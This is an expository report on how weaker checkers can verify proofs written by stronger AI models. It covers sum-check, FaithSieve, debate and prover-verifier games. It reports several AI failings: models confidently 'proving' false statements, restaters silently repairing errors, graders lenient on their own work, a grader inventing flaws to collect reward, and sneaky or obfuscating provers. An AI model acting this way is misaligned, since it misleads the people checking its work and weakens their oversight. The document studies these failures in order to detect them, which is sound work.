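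Making a restatement useful also conflicts with keeping it faithful. People ask for a restatement because the original leaves too much out, so a useful one has to add material the original lacks. That material may be a routine calculation that any specialist would have supplied, or it may be a new idea without which the proof fails, in which case the weaker model has repaired the proof. Either can take half a page of smooth prose, so the reader cannot tell them apart unless the model marks what it added.

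### One wrong step, restated twice

The inference "divisible by 4 and by 6, hence by 24" is invalid because 4 and 6 share the factor 2. For example, 12 is divisible by both but not by 24. The same inference is valid for two numbers with no common factor, such as 8 and 3.

A manuscript could use the invalid step to argue that n³ − n is divisible by 24 whenever n is odd. The product (n − 1)n(n + 1) is divisible by 4 because n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and by 6 because it is a product of three consecutive numbers. The manuscript then wrongly infers from these two facts that the product is divisible by 24. The conclusion is true, and numerical tests will support it. For n = 3, 5 and 7, the values are 24, 120 and 336, all multiples of 24.

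A model might restate this proof as follows. One of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so (n − 1)(n + 1) is divisible by 8. One of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 24.

Every step of the restatement is correct, and it proves the theorem, but it corrects an invalid step in the manuscript without saying so. Someone who reads only the restatement will approve the manuscript without having seen the error. This does no harm if only the theorem matters, but the author may repeat the mistake, and other people may reuse the invalid step.

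Suppose the manuscript goes on to claim that n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 24 for every whole number n. The product is divisible by 4, since n² is a multiple of 4 when n is even, and n² − 1 is when n is odd. It is also divisible by 6, since it equals n(n³ − n). The manuscript again concludes that the product is divisible by 24. This time the conclusion is false, because n = 2 gives 4 × 3 = 12.

A weaker model can still produce a restatement that reads well but is wrong. It might write n²(n² − 1) as (n − 1) · n · n · (n + 1) and call this a product of four neighbouring factors. It might then argue that at least two of them are even, one of these is a multiple of 4, and one factor is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 8 × 3 = 24. This closely resembles the standard proof that the product of four consecutive numbers is divisible by 24, but here n appears twice and n + 2 is missing.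 The claim fails at n = 2, where the factors are 1, 2, 2 and 3 and none is a multiple of 4, and at every fourth number after that. A reader who tests n = 3, 4 and 5 will get 72, 240 and 600, which are all multiples of 24, and may well stop there.

The restater could also make the argument with 8 and 3 work by starting with "let n be odd". The restatement is then a sound proof of a weaker theorem. Both versions end with "divisible by 24", so a reader who compares only the last lines will miss the change. Dropping a condition can instead make a true theorem false. Without "n is odd", the manuscript's first theorem is false, since n = 2 gives 6, which is not divisible by 24.

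### Invented arguments, skipped steps and shared errors

The argument about four neighbouring factors is made up for this example, but models do invent facts to complete a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, includes an algebra problem that asks for a proof of a false statement, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced a purported proof. According to the human expert who marked it, the main mistake was claiming that K[x, y], the polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain. In a principal ideal domain, every ideal (a certain kind of subset) consists of the multiples of one element. This is true of polynomials in one variable, which may be why the claim looks like a textbook fact, but in two variables the polynomials with no constant term are a counterexample.

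Identifying an error isn't always enough either. Another problem in *QEDBENCH* involved a theorem about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total weight. One direction of the theorem was false. GPT-5 Pro identified the error but then gave a proof of a different claim, which was also false.

A weaker model that finds no argument for a hard step can restate the proof and leave that step as hard as it was. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* quotes an example from the First Proof submissions. The problem was to determine whether a certain order-reversing map exists. The AI-written solution asserted that its map had the required property, and the referees objected that it gave no calculation or argument to support the claim. A faithful restatement would have to repeat the assertion. If the model also changes "which is precisely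 the asserted reversal" to "it is easy to see that the order reverses", the passage becomes easier to read but still gives no calculation or argument for the step.

Weaker models may be especially prone to this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models write proofs in an unfamiliar formal language and reports that some left out almost the entire proof except for boilerplate. A program can detect such a gap in a formal language, but only a reader can find it in prose.

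Asking several models will not catch these problems if the models share blind spots, as readers from one field do. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes a mathematician's experience of asking chatbots about conjectures. Their arguments were mostly right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of research, and on one question every model tried made the same subtle mistake. If the original proof contained that mistake, those models would probably all restate it with approval.

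*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, reports similar results. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to the 2026 USA Math Olympiad earned 47.0% of the marks after human review. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded the same solutions at 66.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own work at 58.9%. Two models from different companies thus gave the same flawed proofs too many marks. GPT-5.4's grade matched the human-reviewed 47.0%, so the tendency isn't universal, but a reader without human marks would not know which grader to believe.

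### How often models "prove" false statements

The weaker model also has to avoid accepting the manuscript's claims uncritically. The manuscript presents its theorem as true, often in confident prose, and the request to rewrite the proof implies that there is one.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how models respond to a false statement presented as a theorem. They had GPT-5 mini turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false but plausible claims. For instance, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined the altered statements and removed the meaningless or obvious ones, leaving 504.

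Ten models received these statements without being warned that they were false. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. A model classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of the 250 responses that people had also labelled.

GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 21.5% of the proof problems whose true version it could solve, and of 47.7% of those it could not. Most of the other models showed a similar gap, though Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any. (Another model decided which problems counted as solved, and it can err.) A model that restates a stronger model's work will usually be dealing with a theorem it could not have proved itself, so the higher rate is more relevant to restatement than the average.

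MathArena has since built a research-level successor called BrokenArXiv. Its developers take statements from the abstracts of recent papers and change them so that they contradict the paper, for example by reversing an implication. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it has no proof. On 87 statements from February to April 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these pass rates:

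| Model | Did not claim to prove the false statement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove more than 95% of the false statements. The models tested date from the first half of 2026, and the jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the rates can improve quickly. The rates also vary so much between models that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

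A model can score highly on such a test just by rejecting most statements. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) point out in *Euston* that the official BrokenArXiv sets contain only false statements, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. They therefore built a balanced test of 200 true and 200 false statements. A small open model with 8 billion parameters called 38.5% of the true statements false and 38.0% of the false ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. After training, it rejected 79.0% of the false statements, but also 51.5% of the true ones. By Bayes' rule, a rejection from the trained model multiplies the odds that a statement is false by 79.0/51.5, or about 1.5. This is weak evidence, and a reader who relied on it would discard about half of the true statements. Larger models may do much better, and the balanced test is the right way to find out.

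None of these experiments measures restatement directly. The models had to prove a false statement, whereas a restater rewrites a finished argument. The argument gives the restater more to check, but its confident prose could also lead the restater to accept errors, so the error rate could be higher or lower. A checker can measure the error rate of a particular restater by planting errors in a copy of the proof.

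Telling the model to look for mistakes before it starts can make its restatement more correct but less informative about the original. When Petrov and colleagues tried this, the rate of false proofs fell, with an improvement of 34.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. However, most of the gain came from responses in which the model detected the error and solved the intended problem without mentioning the change. That is acceptable for a student who wants a correct proof, but someone checking a manuscript needs to know that the original contained an error.

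### What a restatement is good for

A restatement by someone who understands the proof can replace the original. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts took 49 pages to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. If specialists can fill in the details of that half page, they no longer need the 49 pages to believe the theorem. The article adds that shortening a proof requires understanding it, and a model that does not understand the proof can shorten it only by leaving things out.

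A weaker model's restatement is more useful for finding errors than for settling whether a proof is correct. In *Pseudo-Formalization*, a model splits a proof into small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks the modules one at a time. One contest proof showed that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d, but later used this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in S must have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the original, the two passages were far enough apart to hide the difference. The restatement put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the model found the mistake.

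The paper also reports a test of the method on 16 First Proof submissions in which referees had found 24 errors. A single run of the method found 66% of the errors, while the same model reading the original found 54%. A similar share of the objections was justified in both cases (77% and 76%). The 12-point difference in detection amounts to only about three errors.

The instructions forbid the restater to "repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix the proof" or to add justifications that the original lacks. A separate call to the model then compares each module with the original, looking for claims that have become stronger or weaker, omitted arguments, added arguments, changes in notation, misread reasoning, and assumptions that have moved. It is told not to judge whether the mathematics is correct. If it reports a discrepancy, the restater tries again, up to three attempts in all. The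 program then uses the last version even if the comparison still reports any, which is reasonable for an experiment but not for a reader who intends to rely on the outcome.

Even much simpler tasks need such instructions. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) had models transcribe students' handwritten solutions, and the prompt told them in capital letters to preserve errors and not to correct the student's mathematics.

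*Pseudo-Formalization* reports that performance on 200 contest proofs fell only slightly when the comparison with the original was removed, but much more when the last stage was removed. In that stage, a model takes the errors found in the restatement, goes back to the original, and decides which are real and which the rewriting introduced. Without it, the method did worse than a model that only read the original. The last stage also regrades each step and can add errors that the earlier stages missed, so false alarms from the rewriting may not account for the whole loss. Still, the result is a good reason to check any error found in a restatement against the original before reporting it as an error in the proof.

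### How to use one

A restater should first show how its version corresponds to the original proof. The checker numbers the original steps. The restater then labels each of its own steps as unchanged, expanded, changed or added, and gives the number of the original step it comes from, if there is one. It also lists every original step it left out. This is a lot of bookkeeping for a 166-page paper, so it makes sense to begin with the lemmas on which the main theorem depends.

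The restater should also list the steps it did not understand and copy them word for word into its version instead of filling them in. For each one, it should state what is missing, such as "I cannot see why 4 and 6 give 24". A general confidence score is a poor substitute. When Petrov and colleagues had two models answer each false statement 16 times and report their confidence, picking the most or least confident answer barely reduced the rate of false proofs. An empty list is also suspect, particularly if the model could not have proved the theorem.

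The next step is to get a second restatement from a different developer's model, in a new conversation. The conversation should be new because earlier messages easily influence a model's answers. When Petrov and colleagues made it appear that a model had come up with the false theorem itself, the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6%. The second model should see the original and not the first restatement, or it may just reword the first model's mistakes.

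The checker then lines up both versions against the original. For the proof about n³ − n with n odd, the result might look like this:

| Original | First restatement | Second restatement | Question about the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The product is divisible by 4 | Changed: divisible by 8 | Unchanged | Does a later step need 8? |
| 2. It is divisible by 6 | Changed: divisible by 3 | Unchanged | Why is 3 enough here? |
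| 3. Hence it is divisible by 24 | Changed: 8 and 3 have no common factor | Not understood: 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 | Does step 3 follow from steps 1 and 2? |

Either restatement alone would have been enough to raise the last question, provided that the restater had labelled its changes accurately. With both, the checker is less likely to miss the question and can also answer it, since the second restater's counterexample, 12, refutes the step and the first restater's argument shows how to repair it. The checker can then record that the theorem is true, that the original proof's third step is invalid, and that a short repair exists.

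When two restatements agree with each other but not with the original, the difference still needs an explanation. Both models may have made the same repair, which someone who compared only the restatements would miss. Letting a model choose the better version is also a mistake. In another of Petrov and colleagues' experiments, a model picked the best of its own four answers to each false statement. A truthful answer was often among the four, but the model often chose a convincing false proof over a correct objection, so the selection lowered the rate of false proofs by less than 9%.

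When a restatement diverges from the original, the original may still be correct. The restater may have misread a definition or found a nicer proof of the same lemma. The checker settles each divergence by rereading the original text, with a specialist's help if necessary, and records the answer next to the step. Anything the restater added needs its own check, as any repair does.

An example with invented percentages shows how much the map and the list of unexplained steps can help. Suppose that 80% of manuscripts are correct, and that a restater turns 95% of these into a clean restatement, one in which the reader finds nothing wrong. If it also does this for 60% of the wrong manuscripts, because it hides their errors, then a clean restatement raises the probability that the original is correct only from 80% to about 86%. If the map and the list cut the 60% to 20%, the probability rises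 to 95%. A clean restatement, like good prose, is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong originals are less likely than correct ones to produce it.

The same precautions apply to other rewritten versions of a proof, including a summary of the producing model's reasoning and a translation into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) found mismatches between a Lean translation and the written proof.

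## How a weaker checker can test a stronger prover

A weaker model that cannot reliably restate a proof may still be able to judge whether it is correct, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm this within a minute by multiplying them, regardless of who or what found them.

### The sum-check protocol

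Interactive proofs, from theoretical computer science, are a much stronger version of this. A checker with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited power, chooses some questions at random, and rejects the claim if the answers are inconsistent. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced one of the best-known examples, the sum-check protocol, in 1990.

In this protocol, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs that consist of 0s and 1s. Take the polynomial

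g(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3x.

It has eight such inputs, and its values there add up to 18. A checker could easily calculate eight values, but a polynomial in 50 variables has more than 10¹⁵, and the protocol spares the checker from calculating them all. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by a prime, here 101, although no number in this example gets that large.

1. The prover leaves x open, adds up g over the values of y and z, and sends the result, 14x + 2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 16 = 18, as claimed. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives 72.
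2. The prover now has to justify 72. It fixes x at 5, leaves y open, adds up over z, and sends 12y + 30. The checker gets 30 + 42 = 72 and picks y = 4, which gives 78.
3. With x = 5 and y = 4, the prover sends 8z + 35. The checker gets 35 + 43 = 78 and picks z = 6, which gives 83.
4. The checker calculates g(5, 4, 6) = 20 + 48 + 15 = 83 without the prover's help, and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 20. The true polynomial, 14x + 2, has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 18, so the prover has to send a different one and might choose 16x + 2. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0. If the checker picks 5, the prover's polynomial gives 82 instead of the correct 72, and the prover has another false claim to defend. The false claim goes undetected only if the checker randomly picks the one value where the false and true polynomials agree. The probability of this is at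 most 1/101 in each round, or about 3% over three rounds. With 50 variables and a prime near one billion, a false claim about a polynomial of this simple type would go undetected about once in 20 million attempts.

The protocol works because a false total makes almost every later value false, so a random test is likely to expose it. Errors in a prose proof don't spread like this. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who reads ten steps at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that after one wrong intermediate claim, the rest of an argument can be locally valid, with no visible sign of the error. Computer scientists can encode a proof so that any error does spread, but the encoding starts from a formal proof, which a kernel could check anyway.

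The checker can also do the last step of the protocol reliably on its own. With a prose proof, however, the last step is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a weaker checker may judge wrongly.

### What model graders are asked

A model grader reads a problem and a written proof and returns a verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one to list the issues it finds and then score the proof: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. Other researchers ask the grader for a mark out of seven, as in a mathematical olympiad, or for a verdict on every step.

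Researchers evaluate graders by comparing their verdicts with those of experts. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 AI-written proofs for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. All of them had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 10% of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If judges err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.905.

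GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels on 89.3% of 292 test proofs. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader would match only 95% of them, and GPT-5's own error rate would be roughly 6%. That would make it about as reliable as one human judge on competition problems.

As on BrokenArXiv, however, a grader can get a deceptively good score by rejecting everything. Only 36% of the test proofs here were correct, so rejecting them all would have earned 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. It helps to count missed errors (flawed proofs the grader passes) separately from false alarms (sound proofs it rejects), because false alarms take up specialists' time, while missed errors can put a false theorem into the literature.

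### Missed errors

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 graders on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of correct steps a grader passes and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so a grader that passes everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%. Weak graders passed almost every step, so Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%.

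They missed some serious errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, approved both steps.

The same experiment offers the most direct evidence about weak checkers and strong provers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a set of solutions and then graded all three sets. All of them caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, the weakest set. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. But all three models judged steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps. This supports the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one, though a model's ability to check still seems to depend on its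 ability to solve, since the ranking of the graders roughly followed how well they solve hard problems.

Research papers are harder to check than olympiad solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* includes a test on 100 mathematics preprints whose human authors later corrected 109 errors. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini had still not detected about 40% of the errors, whether it read the original papers or restated them in modules first. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so this is not the best graders can do.

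In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked graders for exact marks on 48 solutions to the 2025 USA Math Olympiad in which people had planted errors. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, which someone checking a new theorem would not have, the best score was 0.53.

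In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, GPT-5 did no better when it could see the official solution (89.0%, against 89.3% without it). Graders there only had to decide whether a proof was correct, so a model's judgment of correctness may be more trustworthy than its mark out of seven.

### False alarms

Graders can also be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from recent research, reports that model graders tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that would not matter to a person. In the test on 100 preprints, the graders raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have identified real errors that the papers' authors had not disclosed.

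Shao and colleagues noticed another problem with their grader's training. The grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the same low score an expert had given it, even if it invented the flaw it reported. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. Adding this model's assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

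A checker can apply the same idea without training a model. The grader should quote the step it objects to and state what is wrong, ideally with a counterexample. Someone should then check the objection. Shao and colleagues found that checking an objection is easier than finding one, so a person who could not have spotted the flaw may well be able to confirm it.

### FaithSieve: formal checks of single steps

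A grader's objection is more convincing if a computer can confirm it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe a system that uses Lean to check individual steps of a written proof. (Formalizing a whole proof is a different and much larger job.)

A model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and goal before and after each one. It rates how suspicious each step looks, selects the earliest suspicious step and a few before it, and turns each into a precise claim. A calculator program checks purely numerical claims. The model translates the others into Lean and tries to prove either the claim or, if the step looks wrong, its negation. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have missed a proof that exists.

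Whether a check catches an error depends on which claim is tested. The n³ − n example contains the invalid inference "divisible by 4 and by 6, hence by 24". The right claim to check is that every number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, and Lean will accept 12 as a counterexample. If the model instead checks whether n³ − n is divisible by 24 for odd n, it can prove this by another route, and the invalid step goes undetected.

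The Lean version also has to mean the same as the original claim. FaithSieve scores each translation on how well it preserves the premises, the conclusion and the overall meaning:

score = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning.

A translation that keeps three of four premises and the exact conclusion, and gets 0.9 for overall meaning, scores √0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.78. If a score is too low, the model revises the translation. If revision does not help, the system disregards the result from Lean.

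Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 proofs in algebra and number theory. The table shows the share of proofs for which it identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| FaithSieve with a looser faithfulness test | 70.9% | 70.9% |

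Most of the small model's gain came from splitting the proof into steps, and most of GPT-5.4's came from the formal checks. With the full system, the small model, with only 9 billion parameters, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 did when it only read the proof, which is encouraging for weaker checkers. When the standards for faithful translation were looser (last row), GPT-5.4 did worse than it had without Lean, because successful Lean proofs of the wrong statements misled it.

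These results do not show that FaithSieve can catch a stronger prover's mistakes, because GPT-4o wrote all the proofs and is much weaker than GPT-5.4. The system also did less well in some advanced fields, such as convex analysis, where it located the first error in only 60% of cases.

### Calibrating a grader with planted errors

Published benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well a grader will do on a particular manuscript. A checker can measure this by collecting, for example, 20 sound proofs of similar length from the same field and planting one fatal error in a copy of each. The grader then reads all 40 proofs in random order, each in a separate conversation.

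Suppose it passes 18 of the 20 sound proofs and 8 of the 20 flawed ones. It raises false alarms on 10% of sound proofs and misses 40% of errors. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is sound by

(18/20) / (8/20) = 2.25.

If the checker initially gave the manuscript an 80% chance of being sound, or odds of 4 to 1, a pass raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A rejection multiplies the original odds by (2/20) / (12/20), or one sixth, which lowers the chance to 40%. The proof could still easily be sound, so somebody has to examine the objection.

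Forty proofs give only a rough estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 20 is 19% to 64%, so the true probability that a proof is correct after a pass could be from about 85% to 95%.

A second pass by the same grader adds much less, since it is prone to miss the same errors. The checker can measure this too, by regrading the 40 proofs. In the table, the grader passes 17 sound and 7 flawed proofs both times. When another company's model does the second reading, 16 sound and 4 flawed proofs pass both readings.

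| What passed the manuscript | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Odds multiplied by | 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, once | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2.25 | 90% |
| The same grader, twice | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2.43 | 91% |
| Two different graders | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4.00 | 94% |

Two fully independent passes, each as informative as the first, would have raised the probability to 95%.

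These numbers are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B grade each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning, but taking a majority vote barely improved its score. A single run with more reasoning raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9. On the First Proof submissions, extra runs hardly increased the share of referee-identified errors that a model found when it read the original proofs, but they raised the share from 66% to 71% when it read restated modules.

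Rejecting a proof if any run of the checker reports an error will catch more errors, but it will also reject more sound proofs. If each run independently reports a false error in 1% of sound proofs, 64 runs will reject 47% of them.

It also matters who wrote the proof. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call, without seeing its earlier reasoning. In the Open Proof Corpus, OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three models compared. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* measures this leniency as

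P(accept | incorrect, own) − P(accept | incorrect, other).

A checker could calculate the same difference for models from the producing model's company, which may share its blind spots.

Calibrating a checker on planted errors probably overestimates its ability, because planted errors tend to be easier to find than a strong model's own. If someone changes a constant from 4 to 6, the next line may still use 4, and the mismatch reveals the error. When a model makes a mistake, it usually builds the following steps on it, so they are consistent with the mistake. The mistake has also passed any checks the model and its owner carried out. Results also depend on who plants the errors. When Ospanov and colleagues had a model plant errors in solutions to olympiad problems, graders' agreement with the intended marks was on average 0.07 higher than when people planted errors in solutions to the same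 problems.

If the grader in the example misses 60% of the producing model's errors instead of 40%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability that the proof is correct from 80% to 86%. The original 90% is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

Real errors make better test material than planted ones. A checker can give a grader the faulty and corrected versions of the October manuscripts whose proofs OpenAI repaired, with web search switched off so that the grader cannot look up the answer. Few such manuscripts exist, so planted errors are still necessary. A person has to confirm that each planted error breaks the proof, since changing "less than or equal to" into "less than" may leave the proof valid. The planted errors therefore have to go into proofs that someone understands, which may be simpler than the manuscript being checked.

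### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

A checker that grades a proof alone has to find any errors itself. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second strong model looks for errors, and the weaker checker only judges the dispute. For a proof of 1,000 steps, the prover could divide the argument into ten parts and state what each part establishes. The second model picks the part it considers wrong, and the prover divides that part into ten again. After three rounds, a single step is left, which the checker can read without following the rest of the proof.

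This works only if the opponent knows where the flaw is. A dishonest prover can divide an argument into parts so difficult that no one can tell which is false, even if both models know that one part is. An opponent who guesses will usually pick a sound part, and the judge, seeing a valid step, will side with the prover. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. It can also arise without dishonesty, because a model that has made a mistake in a 166-page proof without noticing can defend every part sincerely.

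In their protocol, the prover still divides the argument into smaller claims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. Instead, it assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then dispute one claim's probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose the prover offers 100 claims and the estimator gives each a probability of 97%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the argument fails unless the prover can show that at least one of the estimator's probabilities is too low. If the argument contains a flaw that neither model can locate, the prover cannot reliably identify a probability that is too low, and it loses on average.

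Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a suitable way of dividing the argument, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. The main assumption is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's coauthors found and fixed the error.

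Stability is hard to achieve in mathematics because most proofs need every step, and smaller changes can break a longer chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many imprecise judgments. That is sensible for most subjects, but it would count against many correct proofs. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so it errs towards false alarms. A prover could make its case more stable by adding independent evidence, such as a second proof of a critical lemma.

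The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly and that each model plays nearly as well as it can against the other. Even then, the estimator's guarantee is an average over many questions and does not apply to any particular theorem. Only the judge can be weak, because the estimator needs computing power close to the prover's. The theorem's proof constructs the estimator by having the prover play repeatedly against itself. When the prover is an unreleased model, its owner may be the only one able to supply such an estimator.

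### Training provers to write checkable proofs

Another approach is to train the prover so that a weaker checker can follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a larger "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that it accepted. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check.

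Later work still trained a prover against a verifier, but the verifier was no longer weaker than the prover. Shao and colleagues rewarded their prover mainly for proofs that their grader scored highly, and partly for assessing its own proofs honestly, so that admitting an error earned more reward than denying it. They initialised the prover with the grader's weights, so the two were about equally capable. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The grader scored proofs for rigour, and the training did not test whether a weaker reader could follow them.

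*Pseudo-Formalization* suggests going back to legibility by training models to write proofs directly in the modular form it uses for restatements, but leaves this to future work. Only someone who controls the model can train it this way, so readers outside the company have to work with the prose the model already writes.

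## What access to the producing model and its reasoning adds

The owner of the producing model can give a checker a good deal more than the finished proof. There are four kinds of access:

- The record of the run covers the prompts, attempts, failures and computing time. It shows how the company arrived at the proof it published.
- The full reasoning trace can show where the model struggled and what it assumed.
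- Questioning the model lets a checker ask it to expand a step, defend a lemma or write a formal version.
- Running the model on problems with known answers lets a checker measure how often its proofs are wrong.

In August and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published partial run records and model-written accounts of the reasoning behind several results. At the time, only the companies could run the models.

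### When the origin of a proof matters

The validity of a proof step does not depend on who wrote it. Someone who can check every step of a complete proof therefore does not need the prompts or failed attempts to determine whether it proves the theorem.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example. Hindustan Times reported that the Lean Focused Research Organization, one of the two groups that certified it, needed only Alpöge's roughly 17 million lines of Lean code to declare "full confidence" in the proof. The account of how the proof was produced was much less reliable, but this did not affect the Lean check. Alpöge wrote that his description of Claude's part, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times also reported that he had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, but according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted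 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that figure was a joke for which he later apologized.

Most of the October manuscripts have no formal version, and specialists have time to read only parts of them. The model's reasoning trace can help them decide which steps to check and which to take on trust. As an invented example, suppose a proof has 200 steps, one of them fatally wrong, and a specialist can read 20 and recognizes the error 70% of the time on reaching it. Reading 20 steps at random finds the error with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If the trace shows which 20 steps gave the model the most trouble, and half of all fatal errors are in such steps, reading those finds it with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A dependency map would also beat a random choice, but a trace could add information that the map lacks.

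How a proof was produced also matters for claims about the model. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from one agent responding to one prompt. Readers can't check this from a proof's text, which would look the same if a mathematician had suggested the method or if the run had been the only success in 100 attempts. Andrew Sutherland therefore told the magazine that until OpenAI releases the model and other people can reproduce the results, readers should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

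A valid proof cannot settle disputes about credit. According to Information Age, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. A full record of what OpenAI's agents read would be relevant evidence.

### The record of the run

A prompt can supply some of the mathematics used in a proof. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the prompt behind one First Proof solution included the advice "Try using a BSS barrier type argument", which names a specific technique. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which took part in First Proof, but the point is fair regardless. The hint does not affect the proof's validity, but it weakens the claim that the model found the idea.

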